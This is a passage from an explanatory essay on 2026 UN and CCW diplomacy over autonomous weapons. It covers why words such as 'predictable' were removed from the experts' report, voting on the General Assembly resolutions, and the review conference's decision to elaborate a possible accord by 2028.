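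These objections had some merit. A lawyer could not tell whether an unqualified requirement that weapons be predictable applied to their behaviour, their success or the harm they cause. Adding "adequately" would have made the requirement more workable, but it would still have been unclear which of these had to be predictable.

The next morning, according to the United Nations, the chair presented a new draft that kept the words and explained them. It no longer contained a paragraph telling states not to make, buy or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. The United Nations records that Peru praised the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability that afternoon, and Chile regretted that explainability no longer had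 equal standing with them.

The group adopted its final report the following night. According to the United Nations, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which helps explain why the report is dated 4 September although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The final version also leaves out design and development, and ethical considerations.

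Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not identify who asked for this deletion. The American delegate had said on 3 September that legal principles should be stated accurately and that anything else should be clearly distinguished from them. A state with that concern could well have objected to words with no settled legal meaning, whether or not it also wanted fewer restrictions.

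Some of the substance remained. The chair told a later meeting, according to a UN transcript, that the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is closer to outcome predictability than to a demand for transparent software, but understanding an effect is easier than predicting it, as the example of the mine shows.

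The loss of the reference to design also matters because the ICRC's ban would apply to weapons designed to have unpredictable effects, as well as those used in that way, so it could stop a weapon before it reached a battlefield. A rule about use relies on commanders to recognise an unsuitable place. This worried critics of Wood's case for limiting autonomous weapons instead of banning them. States that have joined Additional Protocol I still have to review new weapons during development, but they do so in private.

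### The votes and the review conference

In the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, most states want to go further. In December 2024, 166 states voted for resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York on autonomous weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC says 163 states support that call, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such resolutions do not bind states to any rule about weapons.

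Support was narrower among the states that would have to agree in Geneva. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument based on the experts' work. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its members but far from consensus. Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that existing law already applied, and that autonomous weapons could have big humanitarian advantages. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate, and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute.

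The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to complete the negotiations. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

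The choice of verb was deliberate. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the next two years of work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of armed conflict and which they can only regulate. A treaty remains possible because, Anews reports, the experts may also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

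The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep every element of the draft and begin negotiations in 2027. By the end of November, states had not committed to negotiate, and the text they would be working from did not include the word "predictable".

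### Agreement as evidence

When every party can block a decision, the agreed text contains only what none of them was prepared to block. The deletion of "predictable" is therefore evidence that at least one state objected to the word or traded it for something else, not that most states think predictability is unimportant. Several states had argued for it two days earlier.

States can also accept the same words while disagreeing about what they mean. Before the United Nations meeting adopted the report, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It added that references to human control and judgement set no new standard and did not require constant human control of a weapon. Austria wanted the same text to become the basis of a treaty.

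The General Assembly votes are better evidence of how many governments want new rules than of which rules they would accept. A state that voted for negotiations might want weapons to be predictable, "adequately" predictable or merely understandable, and each standard would permit different weapons.

Law and treaty talks cannot settle whether using an unpredictable weapon is right. Anti-personnel mines on village paths were just as dangerous before states agreed to ban them in 1997.
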